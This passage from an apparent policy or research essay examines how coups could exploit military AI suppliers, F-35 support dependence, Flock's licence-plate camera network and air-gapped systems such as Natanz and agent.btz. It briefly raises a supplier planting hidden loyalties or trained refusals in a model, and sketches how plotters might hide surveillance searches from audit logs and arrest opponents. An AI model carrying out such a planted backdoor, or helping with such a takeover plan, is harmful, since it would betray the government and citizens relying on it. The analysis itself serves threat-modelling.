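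If these critics are right, a company could gain the power to block part of a state's armed force from operating, as SpaceX could in Ukraine, without winning an election or breaking into anything. A supplier could misuse trained refusals to make its model fail for units loyal to the government, if it prepared the failure in advance and the tests missed it.

The opposing view is that the limits protect citizens from their own leader. A president who wanted to turn military software on Americans would need to find his opponents and then use force against them, perhaps with weapons that have no crews who might refuse. Anthropic's exclusions cover surveillance that would help him find opponents and weapons that would help him attack them. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for firm limits on how democracies themselves use AI, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Davidson has a similar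 concern, that a head of state might openly demand obedient military AI.

A rule that permits every lawful use offers weak protection during an attempted seizure of power, because officials serving the leader decide what is lawful before judges review it. Anthropic filed its lawsuits on 9 March. Lin granted temporary relief within weeks, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, partly because the country was at war. Lin's final ruling came more than five months after the filing. Even the earliest of these decisions would have come too late to stop a leader who needed the software for only a weekend.

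But a contract is also a weak check on such a leader. Someone prepared to overthrow the constitution would ignore a software company's terms of service, and Anthropic could not see that he had broken them. A refusal trained into the model could obstruct him, unless he had another model ready. However, the majority called this technique manipulation, and it could also stop a legitimate commander. Suppliers therefore cannot provide an effective check without having something like a veto.

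The dispute also shows how a government could take over a supplier's technology without hacking it. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation or to shut the company out. Henderson warned that other contractors would now also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation. Anthropic could afford to refuse, having listed its shares in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker. A smaller firm that depended on military contracts might have removed its limits within the week.

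### The F-35 and the alleged kill switch

Foreign buyers of American weapons face a similar dependence. Nearly twenty allied countries fly or have ordered the F-35, a stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin. After Trump suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, some Europeans began to ask whether he could disable their fighters. Joachim Schranzhofer, a spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt, told the newspaper *Bild* that a "kill switch" was more than a rumour. He offered no public proof, and added that Washington could more easily ground the aircraft through their mission-planning software. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in buying the F-35. He imagined Washington threatening to deactivate Danish weapons if Denmark refused to give up Greenland.

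The Pentagon office that manages the F-35 said the aircraft had no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Lockheed said it delivered all the systems and data customers needed to sustain their aircraft. Nobody has published evidence of a switch, but most customers cannot check because the United States does not give them the aircraft's full source code.

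Even if these denials are accurate, F-35 buyers still depend on the United States in ways that would take effect more slowly. The aircraft uses data files to recognise enemy radars and missiles, and American-run laboratories in Florida prepare those files for most users. Other American software tracks maintenance and orders parts from a pool that the customers share. Israel negotiated more independence than most buyers and can install some of its own electronics.

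If Washington withheld all of this, a Danish F-35 could probably still take off the next morning. Over weeks and months, aircraft would stop flying as parts wore out, and the remaining pilots would get less reliable warnings as enemies changed their radars. The decline could take a long time. Iran kept some of its F-14 fighters flying for decades after the United States stopped supplying parts following the 1979 revolution. It stripped other aircraft, smuggled parts and made its own. A language model cut off from updates would decline more gradually, since software has no parts to wear out.

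If a supplier withholds parts, aircraft stop working gradually, so their owner has time to find substitutes or negotiate, and the supplier never gains control of them. This is useful for putting pressure on an ally over a year, but it would be of little use to plotters who must win within hours, unless they had started early. Officials who quietly delayed parts to an air base loyal to the government for six months could ground much of its fleet before a coup began, and each missing part would look like an ordinary shortage.

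### What several suppliers can and cannot prevent

Buying AI from several companies, as Forethought recommends, would protect an army against a refusal or a withheld update from any one of them. If one model refused to sort incoming missiles, the crew could switch to another. A hidden loyalty in one company's model would affect only part of the army's software.

A second model offers protection only if it is already installed and soldiers know how to use it. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. It relied on Claude in the Iran war after talks with Anthropic had collapsed, which suggests it could not replace the model at once. Separate models also offer less protection if they all run through one company's platform, as the models inside Palantir's Maven do.

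Having more suppliers does not restrain a leader with formal authority, and may help him, because he needs only one company to agree. Hegseth could do without Anthropic partly because he had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed briefs supporting Anthropic, but they did so in their personal capacities and could not commit their employers. Congress could bind every company by passing laws that limit autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance and require each supplier to make its models refuse the same published list of uses. The Pentagon could then no longer escape a limit by changing suppliers, though a leader with his own copy of a model and the engineers to retrain it might still remove the refusals.

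## Flock Safety and police surveillance networks in the United States

Flock Safety is an Atlanta company that makes licence-plate readers, roadside cameras that record the plate, time and place of every passing vehicle in a searchable database. Police departments, shopping centres and neighbourhood associations across the United States bought them separately, mostly to deal with car theft and other local crime. Flock's software lets police search one another's records, and by 2025 an officer in a small town could search for a car across more than 80,000 cameras. Anthropic tried to keep Claude out of the mass surveillance of Americans, but a plotter with a police officer's login could find out where his opponents drive without using a language model.

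### How local purchases became one network

A Flock camera usually stands on a pole, runs on solar power and sends its pictures over the mobile phone network to the company's cloud. Software there records each car's plate, make and colour as text, along with details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker, so police can search for a car even if nobody noted its plate number.

*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025) draws on records from police agencies across Washington state to explain how Flock customers share data. Each customer's cameras form a separate network, and the customer decides who else may search it. The customer can allow nobody, named agencies, agencies in the same state, or police anywhere in the country. An administrator joins the national search by ticking one box in the settings. Private customers can share their pictures with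 the police, as the retailers Home Depot and Lowe's do, but Flock says these customers cannot search police data.

An agency that wants to search cameras nationwide normally has to share its own with all the other agencies, according to 404 Media, a technology news site. This helps explain why the network grew so fast, since a town with five cameras gains the use of tens of thousands by sharing.

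Some police agencies joined Flock's network without buying a camera. The Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona police access Flock's national database for free, and with no contract* reports that at least eight Arizona agencies got access through free agreements or through other agencies. Arizona agencies without paid contracts made more than 110,000 searches. The Phoenix police made over 100,000 of them, under an agreement the city council never voted on.

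Real-time crime centres are rooms where police watch live video from public and private cameras alongside data from plate readers and other sensors. Live video may show who got out of a car and which door they went through, as well as where the car went, which a plate reader already shows. The best-known software for these centres is Fusus, which Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, bought in 2024. Fusus shows the camera feeds on a map with emergency calls and the positions of patrol cars. A shop or a block of flats can register its cameras, so that police know whom to ask for recordings, or install a small device that lets officers watch live. Owners can set conditions, such as access only in an emergency. Flock sells a competing product and its own video cameras.

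### The size of the network

Flock does not publish a list of its cameras, so outsiders have counted them in other ways. Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026) compares their counts. The number of agencies comes from Flock Safety's *Federal Court in Norfolk, VA Upholds Constitutionality of License Plate Recognition Technology* (2026). The number of plate reads comes from a company blog post quoted in Jalopnik's *Here's The Unimaginably Huge Number Of Pictures Taken By Flock Cameras*.

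| Measure | Figure | Who counted, and when in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | More than 120,000, in 6,000 communities | Flock, August |
| Cameras | About 110,000 | Volunteers on OpenStreetMap, September |
| Cameras | Up to 175,000 | A private researcher |
| Cameras that agencies disclose | 39,465, from 1,517 agencies | EyesOnFlock, a tracking project, September |
| Police agencies | 5,000 | Flock, January |
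| Plate reads per month | More than 20 billion | Flock, February |

If the company's figures are right, each camera reads about 5,500 plates a day. The country has nearly 300 million registered vehicles, so the average one would pass a Flock camera about twice a day, though some pass more often. In Norfolk, Virginia, the city's cameras logged one man's car 526 times in about four months, according to SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*.

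Coverage is uneven, with about half of the mapped cameras in five states and four-fifths in urban areas. Georgia has 80 per 100,000 residents, while New York State has 10. Washington, D.C., where a plotter might most want to follow people, has only 90 in all, although the police there have other cameras.

### From a query to a result

Suppose an officer wants to find a car that left the scene of a robbery. She logs in, types the plate or a description, chooses how many networks to search and gives a reason. The software returns photographs of the car with the time and place of each. It can map the car's movements, identify other vehicles that often appear near it, and list every car that visited a particular address. She can also put the plate on a "hot list" and receive an alert the next time a camera detects it.

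A Flock query in Oklahoma gave a sheriff's deputy a month of data on a single car, with more than fifty sightings in several states. A federal judge later found no apparent reason for the search except the car's California plate, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026).

In most places no judge has to approve a search beforehand. The main safeguard is a log that records who searched, when, for which plate, across how many networks and for what stated reason. It does not record what the search found. Every agency whose cameras the officer searched can see the entry in its own log.

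A nationwide search therefore leaves a record in thousands of towns, so some published totals are easy to misread. KCUR's *Flock data from Kansas City, Kansas, got searched 1 million times* (2026) found almost 1.1 million queries of one police department's data. The article gives the period as 24 April to 24 June but also as 30 days, and its headline gives it as six months. Police in Houston and Dallas and the California Highway Patrol made 198,000 of the queries. Most of their officers were probably not looking for anyone in Kansas, so the total is a better indication of how many people can access the data than of how often they looked for a local driver.

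But the volume of searches also makes the log hard to check. Police searched the data from San Jose's 474 cameras nearly 2.5 million times in the second half of 2025, or more than 13,000 times a day, according to Reason's *Georgia Has Arrested At Least 20 Officials* (2026). The reasons officers enter often don't help. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found a search of 82,413 cameras for which an Indiana officer had typed "idk", and another of more than 19,000 with the reason "LMAO". Officers entered "TBD" for over 6,300 searches, according to International Business Times' *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'*. Flock has since replaced the free text with a list of offences. EFF objects that nothing ensures that officers pick the true reason, and a false one will now look more legitimate in the log.

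### Officers, other states and federal agents

The best-documented abuse is by officers with ordinary access who look up people they know. *Dozens of police officers accused of using license plate cameras* (Jacobs) reports that the *Washington Post* found at least 50 officers accused of misusing plate readers, 46 of them with Flock's system. In one case, a police chief in Georgia allegedly searched about 600 times for the cars of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter. The former girlfriend had paid mechanics to look for a tracking device on her car, but there was none.

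Flock introduced software in April 2026 that alerts a department to searches that look unusual for it, and the number of known cases of alleged misuse rose quickly. By the end of July, Georgia had arrested at least 20 officials. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (2026) reports that one had allegedly searched more than 60 times in three weeks through his old account at a sheriff's office after moving to another job. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told the *Post* that the company could not change human nature but could make sure officers knew they would be held accountable.

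Atlanta's police reviewed 115,578 of their own searches from 2026 and flagged about 79 for a closer look, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What to know about Flock Safety* (2026). That is 0.07 percent, which suggests that most officers use the system for work, or at least that their searches look like work. The auditing software compares each officer's searches with the department's usual behaviour. It may well catch an officer who looks up his girlfriend's car 124 times, as prosecutors say one in Milwaukee did. But if a police chief tells the whole department to look for opposition politicians, those searches become the usual behaviour. The department's own administrators also review the alerts.

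Police can search cameras in states whose laws differ from their own. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The logged reason began "had an abortion". The sheriff said her family feared she was bleeding to death and his office wanted to get her to a hospital. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights notes later reporting that the authorities had considered criminal charges against her. Whatever the purpose of the search, police in Washington state supplied pictures for it without anyone there reviewing it.

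Federal agents have used Flock's network through local police. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock, so local officers ran searches on its behalf. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* found more than 4,000 searches in one Illinois town's log that officers had made at federal request, as a favour to federal agents or with a possible immigration purpose. Denver's log contained over 1,400 immigration-related searches between June 2024 and April 2025, mostly by police from elsewhere. Denver police replied that an officer who types "ICE" may be investigating a crime, according to KUNC's *Frequent immigration-related searches of Denver Flock camera data revealed in logs* (2025). Some officers surely were, and nobody has linked the Denver searches to particular arrests. Police in Loveland, Colorado, let a federal agent use their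 search portal directly, according to the ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group.

Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, had its own access to Flock's network. Flock first gave the impression that this was a limited trial with a few consenting departments. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* then showed that the agency had regularly searched almost the whole network, and one police department said it had not known it was sharing data. In Washington state, at least eight agencies had opened their data to the Border Patrol directly. At least ten others had not, yet their logs show Border Patrol searches between May and August 2025. Flock said it had "communicated poorly" and had inadvertently given out inaccurate information. It paused the federal trials and moved federal users into a separate category that national searches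 no longer include.

The University of Washington researchers could not establish whether those ten departments had ticked the box for national sharing without understanding it or whether Flock had given the Border Patrol access some other way. The departments may not have known either. In Renton, the settings listed 91 outside networks that the police could search, but the log shows police searches of up to 6,511.

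Moving federal users into their own category did not stop local officers from searching on their behalf. In January 2026, Florida's wildlife police were running immigration searches that each reached more than 5,000 networks, according to 404 Media. Langley said in August that cities could now block outside searches tied to immigration (Fortune, 2026), but the block works only if the searching officer categorizes the search honestly.

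### Company employees and stolen passwords

Flock's own employees can also use the system. In Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta, resident Jason Hunyar obtained access logs showing that the company's sales staff had opened private cameras at a Jewish community centre, including in its gymnastics room and pool. The mayor said Flock told her that the staff were demonstrating the product to potential customers. 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* reports that cameras at a playground and a school were also accessed. Flock apologised to the centre and agreed to stop using Dunwoody for demonstrations, and the city renewed its contract.

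In *Flock VP Watched Recordings From A Playground Camera 38 Times*, Hunyar (2026) claims that some of these employees no longer appear in the city's user logs. He is a campaigner reading the records himself, and the names could be missing for an innocent reason, such as closed accounts being deleted. But if a supplier can change the list of users, a city can't rely on that list to find out what the supplier did.

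An outsider who steals a password gets whatever access its owner had. In November 2025 Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock's account security. They cited a security firm's finding that passwords for at least 35 customer accounts had been stolen, and they objected that Flock did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code on the user's phone. Flock replied that this check had been the default for new customers for a year and that 97 percent of its police customers used it. The remaining 3 percent of 5,000 agencies is about 150 agencies, and a stolen password from any of them might have let an outsider run a national search.

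In the clearest known case of a borrowed password, police in Palos Heights, Illinois, said a federal drug agent had used the login of one of their detectives for immigration searches without the detective's knowledge. The searches appeared in the log under the detective's name.

### Exposed cameras

In December 2025, 404 Media reported that anybody on the internet could watch at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras, which track people rather than license plates. Its reporters watched one camera zoom in on a woman walking her dog near Atlanta, according to the excerpt in *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* (Schneier, 2026). Flock called the exposure a limited misconfiguration of a small number of devices and said it had corrected the problem.

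One hacked Flock camera held 1.6 million images of some 50,200 vehicles, taken over roughly three weeks, according to Bored Panda's *Had An Abortion, Search For Female*. Reporters from *Wired* and 404 Media studied the copied files in September 2026. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights says Flock, unlike its main competitors, has refused to let independent analysts test its devices, so outsiders have little way to confirm that its repairs work.

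These failures exposed particular streets, so someone trying to follow a person across the country would gain far more from one officer's account than from dozens of open cameras. There are also many more publicly documented cases of misused accounts than of hacked cameras.

### Cancellations, state laws and courts

Flock lost customers in 2026. By August, more than 50 agencies or communities had cancelled, suspended or rejected a contract or switched off cameras, according to a count by the campaign group DeFlock cited in The Spokesman-Review's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network*. By November, more than 80 cities had cancelled or declined to renew plate-reader contracts, according to *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026). That is little more than one percent of the communities Flock says it serves. In December,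 the company said it would cut 28 percent of its workforce.

Leaving Flock can take time. Phoenix let its free agreement lapse in the summer of 2026, but its officers kept searching Flock's system for months because, the city said, the company was slow to remove their access. When Verona, Wisconsin, voted to stop using its three cameras, a Flock employee was unsure whether the company could disable them remotely. The town covered the cameras with black rubbish bags until Flock took them away, according to emails obtained by 404 Media.

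Other places have kept the cameras but restricted access. The sheriff of Hall County, Georgia, cut the number of people with logins from 124 to 24. Denver turned off national searching in April 2025. The police in Lee's Summit, Missouri, now require a written agreement from any outside agency. Narrow sharing settings seem to work. Among the Washington agencies whose logs the university researchers could examine, only three had no immigration-related searches by outsiders, and all three appear to have shared only within the state.

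In August 2026 Flock announced that it would keep data for seven days by default instead of 30, but only for new police customers. It will require every agency to use its auditing software and enter case codes by the end of the year, and it will automatically suspend users whose activity looks abnormal. The ACLU wants agencies to delete data after 48 hours unless it is part of an investigation. Early deletion would limit what a new ruler inherits. He could use seven days of data to see where people went last week, but 30 days would let him work out where they worship and whom they visit. Early deletion would not protect people for long, though, because the cameras would keep recording after he took over and he could have the data kept longer.

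State laws differ widely. California bars agencies from sharing plate data across state lines. Virginia limits searches to certain criminal matters, and Illinois makes outside agencies promise in writing not to use its data to enforce abortion or immigration laws. Flock removed all three states from its national search in 2025 after reporters revealed searches that broke such rules. Missouri's governor has ordered agencies to delete data after 30 days unless a criminal investigation needs it, and Connecticut set a general limit of 21 days, effective October 2026. Georgia makes misuse a crime, which is why so many officers have been arrested there. Congress has passed no law on plate readers, though members of both parties have proposed bills. The Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of Flock in August.

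Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to search Flock's records. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of where a person's phone has been. In January 2026 Mark Davis, a federal judge in Norfolk, ruled that the city's 75 groups of cameras, whose photographs police keep for 21 days, do not track all of a person's movements. His ruling agreed with most earlier ones, but he noted that better technology could "conceivably tip" the balance, according to WTKR's *Federal judge sides with city of Norfolk in Flock camera lawsuit*. The residents who sued appealed to the Fourth Circuit, whose decision would bind federal courts in five states.

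Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma reached the opposite conclusion in October. She called the network "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and excluded the evidence from the deputy's search of the Californian car. A month later, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected her reasoning. He wrote that a plate reader gives only a snapshot of a car on a public road, and that he had to judge the system as it is, not as it may become. Hill's facts seem harder to describe as snapshots, since fifty sightings across several states begin to form a record of the car's movements.

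Even if courts fully adopted Hill's view, it would do little to stop a plotter, because the usual remedy is to exclude the evidence from a trial, and a plotter doesn't plan to prosecute anyone. A warrant requirement built into the software would do more, because a judge would see a list of the opposition's cars before anyone searched for them, rather than the list only appearing in a log afterwards.

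### New York and Xinjiang

New York City built its own network, the Domain Awareness System, which the police department and Microsoft unveiled in 2012. It combines thousands of cameras with plate readers, gunshot detectors, emergency calls and arrest records. E. S. Levine, Jessica Tisch and colleagues, who worked on the system, describe in a 2017 article in *Interfaces* how the department extended it from a counterterrorism centre to the smartphones of officers on patrol. The department's published policy lets it keep plate records for five years, far longer than Flock's default.

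One commissioner, appointed by the mayor, controls all of this. Someone who wanted to misuse it would need only one department's cooperation, but he would reach only one city. Flock's customers are thousands of agencies with their own chiefs and councils. He could not win over all of them, but he might not need to, because one agency with national access can search most of the network, and the whole network runs through a single company's cloud.

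The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, in western China, goes further because it selects people for police to investigate. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019), which examined a police app connected to the platform, found that the platform gathers data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officers' home visits. It flags behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door, then sends officers instructions to investigate. According to a Chinese government bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform identified 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally detained another 706, together about two-thirds of those identified.

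A computer can produce such a list overnight, but people had to visit the homes of everyone on it. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted advertisements for more than 90,000 police and security jobs in Xinjiang over about a year from the summer of 2016. The region also built thousands of small police stations and sent officials to stay in villagers' homes. Even if the platform could have let a small force do the work of a large one, the authorities used it to find more people to arrest and hired more officers to arrest them.

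### Tehran's traffic cameras

Iran's government has used street cameras against its own citizens, including women who go out without a headscarf. On 28 February 2026, an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Days later, the *Financial Times* reported that Israel had been watching through nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years. According to the newspaper's sources, one camera near Khamenei's compound showed where his bodyguards parked, which helped Israeli analysts learn the guards' routines and whom each guard protected.

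The account rests on unnamed people familiar with the operation. Israel has reasons to make its spies look all-seeing, and perhaps also to draw attention away from informers inside Iran. The central claim is still plausible, because in 2022 an Iranian opposition group said it had broken into more than 5,000 of Tehran's cameras, and the city's municipality acknowledged an attack on its computers. It is much less certain how much the cameras contributed to the killing, since the same report also describes an American human source and interference with mobile phone masts near the compound.

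If the report is right, the camera network Iran built to control its population also exposed the officials in charge of it. The cameras apparently kept working for those officials, so they had no loss to notice. An American president, general or judge also has guards and drivers whose cars pass plate readers. By tracking those cars, an intruder could learn the routines of people who would resist a coup without searching for their own cars. However, Israel needed an air force to act on what it learned from the cameras.

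### Finding five hundred people

Suppose plotters want to arrest 500 politicians, judges, officers and journalists in one night. Following one person around the clock takes at least a dozen officers in shifts, so following all 500 would take at least 6,000. An analyst with access to the network might need ten minutes to find a target's car and work out where it usually spends the night. Ten analysts could finish the list in a little over eight hours.

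The count is based on four officers going to each address, each team making three arrests before morning, and one guard for every ten prisoners on each of three shifts. These numbers are rough guesses, and the count leaves out drivers and commanders.

| Officers needed for 500 arrests | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and following people | 6,000 | 10 |
| Arresting them in one night | 670 | 670 |
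| Guarding them | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 6,820 | 830 |

The network cuts the total by almost nine-tenths, which lends some support to the claim that surveillance lets a small force do the work of a large one. But the comparison overstates the network's value, because most people sleep at home and the state already has their addresses. The network would help mainly in finding people who had fled, and they could leave their cars behind or borrow others.

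False alerts would also waste the arresting officers' time. Flock says its cameras read 96 percent of plates correctly. But Blaze Media's *'Americans deserve answers'* (2026) reports that, by Senator Hawley's account to the company, police in Roseville, California, found that only 29 percent of their alerts were right. Both figures could be true, because few passing cars are on a hot list, so even rare misreadings of ordinary plates can outnumber the genuine matches. Officers who trusted such alerts without first comparing the photograph with the plate would chase about seven wrong cars for every three right ones.

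The 820 people who make the arrests and guard the prisoners are harder to do without, because a police drone can follow a suspect but cannot jail him. Unlike a maintainer fuelling a Reaper, an officer at a judge's door can see what he is taking part in, and so can the neighbours. Plotters could hide the purpose of a search more easily than the purpose of an arrest. They might put an opponent's plate on a hot list as a stolen car, and officers who knew nothing of the plot would stop the car. That could work a few times, but if officers detained 500 prominent people as car thieves in one night, they would talk to each other about it.

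Local agencies could also shut the plotters out if they knew about the searches. Denver ended national access to its cameras by changing a setting, and a town can put a bag over a lens in minutes. But the Border Patrol searched the data of at least ten Washington departments for more than three months before researchers reported it, and plotters might need the network for only a few days. The country has roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and many of them would have to notice the searches, understand them and change their settings before the plotters lost most of their coverage. Flock could act faster by closing the plotters' accounts, unless they had someone inside the company or the government had ordered Flock not to.

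Surveillance probably helps a ruler who has already taken power more than a group still trying to take it. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and some 189,000 informers in 1989, for a population of 16 million, and cameras with searchable records could now do much of the informers' work. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition software after protests, and that those that had bought more of it later saw fewer protests under conditions that usually bring people onto the streets. The places it compared already had large police forces. The study suggests that people stay at home when they expect the police to identify them and come for them, and they would have less reason to expect that from a group with ten analysts and nobody to send.

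## Stuxnet, the 2008 Pentagon infection and the limits of air gaps

Owners of dangerous equipment isolate it so that nobody can commandeer it by reaching it over a network, the way a stranger with a stolen password can reach Flock's cameras. Stuxnet, a computer program, probably wrecked machinery at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, even though the control systems there had no internet connection. In 2008 a different program spread through classified US military networks. Both programs got into isolated systems, but their senders gained much less control than a live connection would have given them.

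### What an air gap lets through

An air gap stops an outsider from logging in to a machine, sending it commands or seeing its screen. But it leaves open every route people use to bring in data, repairs and software.

Removable drives are the best-known route into an isolated network. Maintenance laptops are another, since an engineer may plug the same laptop into an isolated machine and later into an ordinary network. Software updates can also carry hidden code. In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence hid a program in an update from SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and about 18,000 customers downloaded it. An administrator could have unknowingly carried that program into an isolated network, but it would probably have done little there because it relied on instructions sent over the internet.

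Suppliers can tamper with equipment before they deliver it. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) mentions reports that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged Turkish-made electrical parts at Natanz's pilot plant. Insiders are already on the machine's side of the gap. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an American intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified systems and gave them to WikiLeaks. She took some of them out on a rewritable CD.

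### Natanz

Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas very fast to separate its lighter atoms. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, at higher concentrations, a bomb. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) draws on journalists' accounts of how the United States and Israel came to attack the plant. President George W. Bush wanted an alternative to backing an Israeli air strike or relying on negotiations. Planning took several years and involved the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Israel's Unit 8200. Neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

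An early version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). Langner (2013) recounts in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that somebody submitted a sample to a virus-scanning website that year, but that no antivirus company understood what it was. A security firm identified Stuxnet in June 2010.

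Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* estimates that five to ten people worked on Stuxnet's code for six months, not counting testers and managers. They would also have needed a copy of the plant's control equipment to practise on. Albright and colleagues point out that if Natanz was the target, the attackers knew things about its equipment that international inspectors did not. Langner argues that later attackers could do something similar without a state's resources. He may be right about writing the code, but learning how a secret plant works is harder. Officers plotting against their own government might already know how its equipment works, which would save them much of that effort.

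Accounts differ on how the code got in. Albright and colleagues suggest that employees unknowingly carried it in on removable drives. Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence supplied information about the plant and helped bring the code in. Each account could be true of a different version of the code.

Once inside, Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed for short periods, about a month apart, while the control room's displays looked normal. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Albright and colleagues inferred this from inspectors' reports and could not confirm that Stuxnet was the cause. Up to 10 percent of these centrifuges broke each year anyway, but at that rate Iran would have lost only about 220 in three months, so ordinary wear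 is a poor explanation for 1,000. A faulty batch is possible but would not explain why the machines ran so long before failing. Iran's president admitted only that malicious software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. Langner cautions that outsiders do not know how many control computers Stuxnet infected.

Analysts also disagree about how much this delayed Iran. Output of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges seem to have failed. In February 2011, Albright's institute concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but not the build-up of enriched uranium, according to the Iran Times. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, thought it achieved at best "a temporary slow-down" in enrichment. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and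 suggests that the attack may have benefited Iran on balance.

Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, so Stuxnet did not stop the programme, but the stock might have grown faster without it. The institute thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. Iran had already installed about 9,000 and lost an estimated 1,000 to routine breakage, so losing another 1,000 to Stuxnet would have been serious. The evidence best fits a temporary setback, a modest result for several years of work by two states.

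### Operation Buckshot Yankee

In October 2008 the NSA discovered a program, later known as agent.btz, on the US military's classified networks. The Pentagon called its response Operation Buckshot Yankee. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which somebody inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code then spread through classified and unclassified computers of Central Command, which ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

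Ellen Nakashima reported in the *Washington Post* in 2011 that the program had reached the classified networks SIPRNet, which carries information up to the level of secret, and JWICS, which carries top-secret intelligence. Every infected computer copied the program to any flash drive a user plugged in, and troops in the field used them constantly because their connections were poor.

The clean-up took nearly 14 months, according to *Wired*. Technicians had to find infected machines, disconnect them and erase their disks. In November 2008 the military banned removable drives on its networks. In February 2010 it allowed approved, government-owned drives again, but only when users had no better way to move data. The infection also strengthened the case for US Cyber Command. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered its creation in June 2009.

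The senders may have got very little from the classified networks. Nakashima explained that the program had to contact an outside computer for instructions before it could steal files, and an NSA analyst found it by noticing those attempts. Lynn wrote that the infection created a foothold from which data could go to servers under foreign control, but nobody has published evidence that classified data left this way. *Wired* reported in 2010 that the two classified networks had only very limited connections to the internet, and some of the officials it interviewed doubted that a foreign spy service was responsible at all. The gap had cut the program off from its sender, but the defenders could still reach it. Shane Harris writes in *@War* that NSA staff answered the program's requests for instructions themselves and told it to shut down.

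### Why sabotage crosses a gap more easily than direction

Stuxnet is consistent with the idea that an air gap protects a system from being directed from outside. It made the centrifuges spin at speeds its senders chose, but they had to choose those speeds in advance. In Symantec's reconstruction of the attack, which the company labels speculative, the key computers were unlikely to have internet access, so the senders put all the sabotage instructions into the program itself.

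Changing the instructions meant sending new code. Symantec traced three waves of infection, which used versions from June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010 and entered through five organisations with a presence in Iran. On average, a version first infected a computer at one of these organisations 19 days after it was completed, and it might then have taken months to reach the centrifuges. The senders also learned the results slowly, through spies or the inspectors' quarterly reports. They could tolerate these delays because the machines in a centrifuge hall do the same thing every day, so instructions are likely to still work six months after they are written.

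Seizing power is much less predictable. The president may escape, or a brigade may refuse to move. Someone directing captured weapons would need to see this and redirect the weapons within minutes. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen discusses, argues that a cyber operation can gain speed, intensity or control only at the expense of the other two. Jason Healey objects that states have achieved little with such operations partly because they have avoided using them when the stakes were high. The stakes in a coup would be very high, but accepting more risk would not connect the plotters to an isolated machine.

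Stuxnet's later history offers some support for Maschmeyer. The March 2010 version had more ways to spread than the first and accounted for 69 percent of the infections Symantec traced. By late September, Stuxnet was on about 100,000 computers worldwide, about 40 percent of them outside Iran. Spreading more widely may have improved its chances of getting into the plant, but it also made discovery more likely.

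Sabotage is still useful to plotters because they know when they intend to act. They could set code to disable an isolated radio system at three o'clock on a Sunday morning without further instructions. But if they learned on Friday that the government suspected them and decided to move early, they could not tell the code to start sooner. They might also never know whether it had reached the radios.

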